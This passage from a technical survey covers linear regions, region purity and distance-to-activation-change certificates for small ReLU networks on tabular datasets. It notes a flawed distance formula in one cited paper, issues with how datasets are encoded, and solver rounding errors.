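| Spambase (email) | 57 | 4,601 | 195 | 1,981 | 11.0% | 4.4% |

Linear regions hold far more records in the networks for tabular data than in the ordinary network for handwritten digits, where no two test images shared a region. In the smallest network for the health survey, one region contains two-thirds of the people tested, probably partly because many of the survey's questions have yes-or-no answers, so many people have nearly identical records. Much of this difference disappears in deeper networks. In the largest Spambase network, the test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email.

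These regions still lack the inequalities between class scores needed to certify a label. Barua and colleagues instead measure each region's purity, the share of its records that belong to its most common true class. In the two-layer Iris network, the two largest regions had purities of 90 and 83 per cent.

They also compute how far each record can move before a unit changes state. For Iris, the median distance was 0.145 standard deviations with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. These distances are unreliable as guarantees because the printed formula divides a unit's pre-activation by the length of the unit's weight vector rather than the length of the pre-activation's gradient with respect to the input. The two lengths generally agree only for the first layer.

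The printed formula overstates the distance for the idle third unit added earlier to the two-input network. The unit's pre-activation is h1 − 2h2, which equals −1 at (1, 0). Its weights, (1, −2), have length 2.24, so the printed formula gives a distance of 0.45. Its gradient with respect to the input is (−1, 3), which has length 3.16, so the true distance is 0.32. Someone who relied on the larger figure could move to a point where the linear formula no longer applies.

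Even a correct radius would be of little use for yes-or-no features. The standard deviation of such a feature is at most 0.5, so changing the answer moves the standardised input by at least 2 units, many times the typical distance for Iris. It is better to change the answer, rerun the network and check whether the activation pattern stays the same.

### The same dataset, encoded differently

Papers that use the same dataset may encode its inputs quite differently. Mohammadi and colleagues use 51 inputs for the Adult dataset because they encode every category and level separately. Jiang and colleagues use 13 attributes and reduce each category to two values, which avoids large one-hot groups. A solver that handles two-valued categories may be much slower with the 51 inputs.

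The HELOC credit data pose another problem because they mix codes such as −7 with actual measurements. Unless researchers separate the codes before scaling a column, a certified interval could include both a code and a number of months.

The search by Mohammadi and colleagues comes closest to certifying a mixed region on these datasets. Each failed attempt certifies a ball of valid records. They ran the search on 500 records from each of Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, mainly using networks with two layers of ten units. With Euclidean (ℓ2) distance on Adult and the credit data, it produced answers where two methods based on SMT solvers could not.

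The paper warns that rounding errors in the solver can become a problem as networks grow, sometimes making the reported distance too large. Someone who only wants a counterfactual would get a slightly worse suggestion, but a certificate based on that distance would be unsound.

Non-linear methods also have little to add on the tabular networks. In the 2024 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the networks were only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression, whose regions are half-spaces. Some of the classifiers were also inaccurate. The three-layer Diabetes network of Maragno and colleagues classified only 64 per cent of its test records correctly, so a certified region could guarantee someone a prediction of good health that is often wrong.

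Larger networks appear mostly in work on images, control tasks and power flow, and nearly all the results for PARADE, LEVIS and PREMAP come from these areas. As an exception, Björklund and colleagues used PREMAP2 to check a small income classifier, but they measured the share of people given each prediction rather than the region around any one person.
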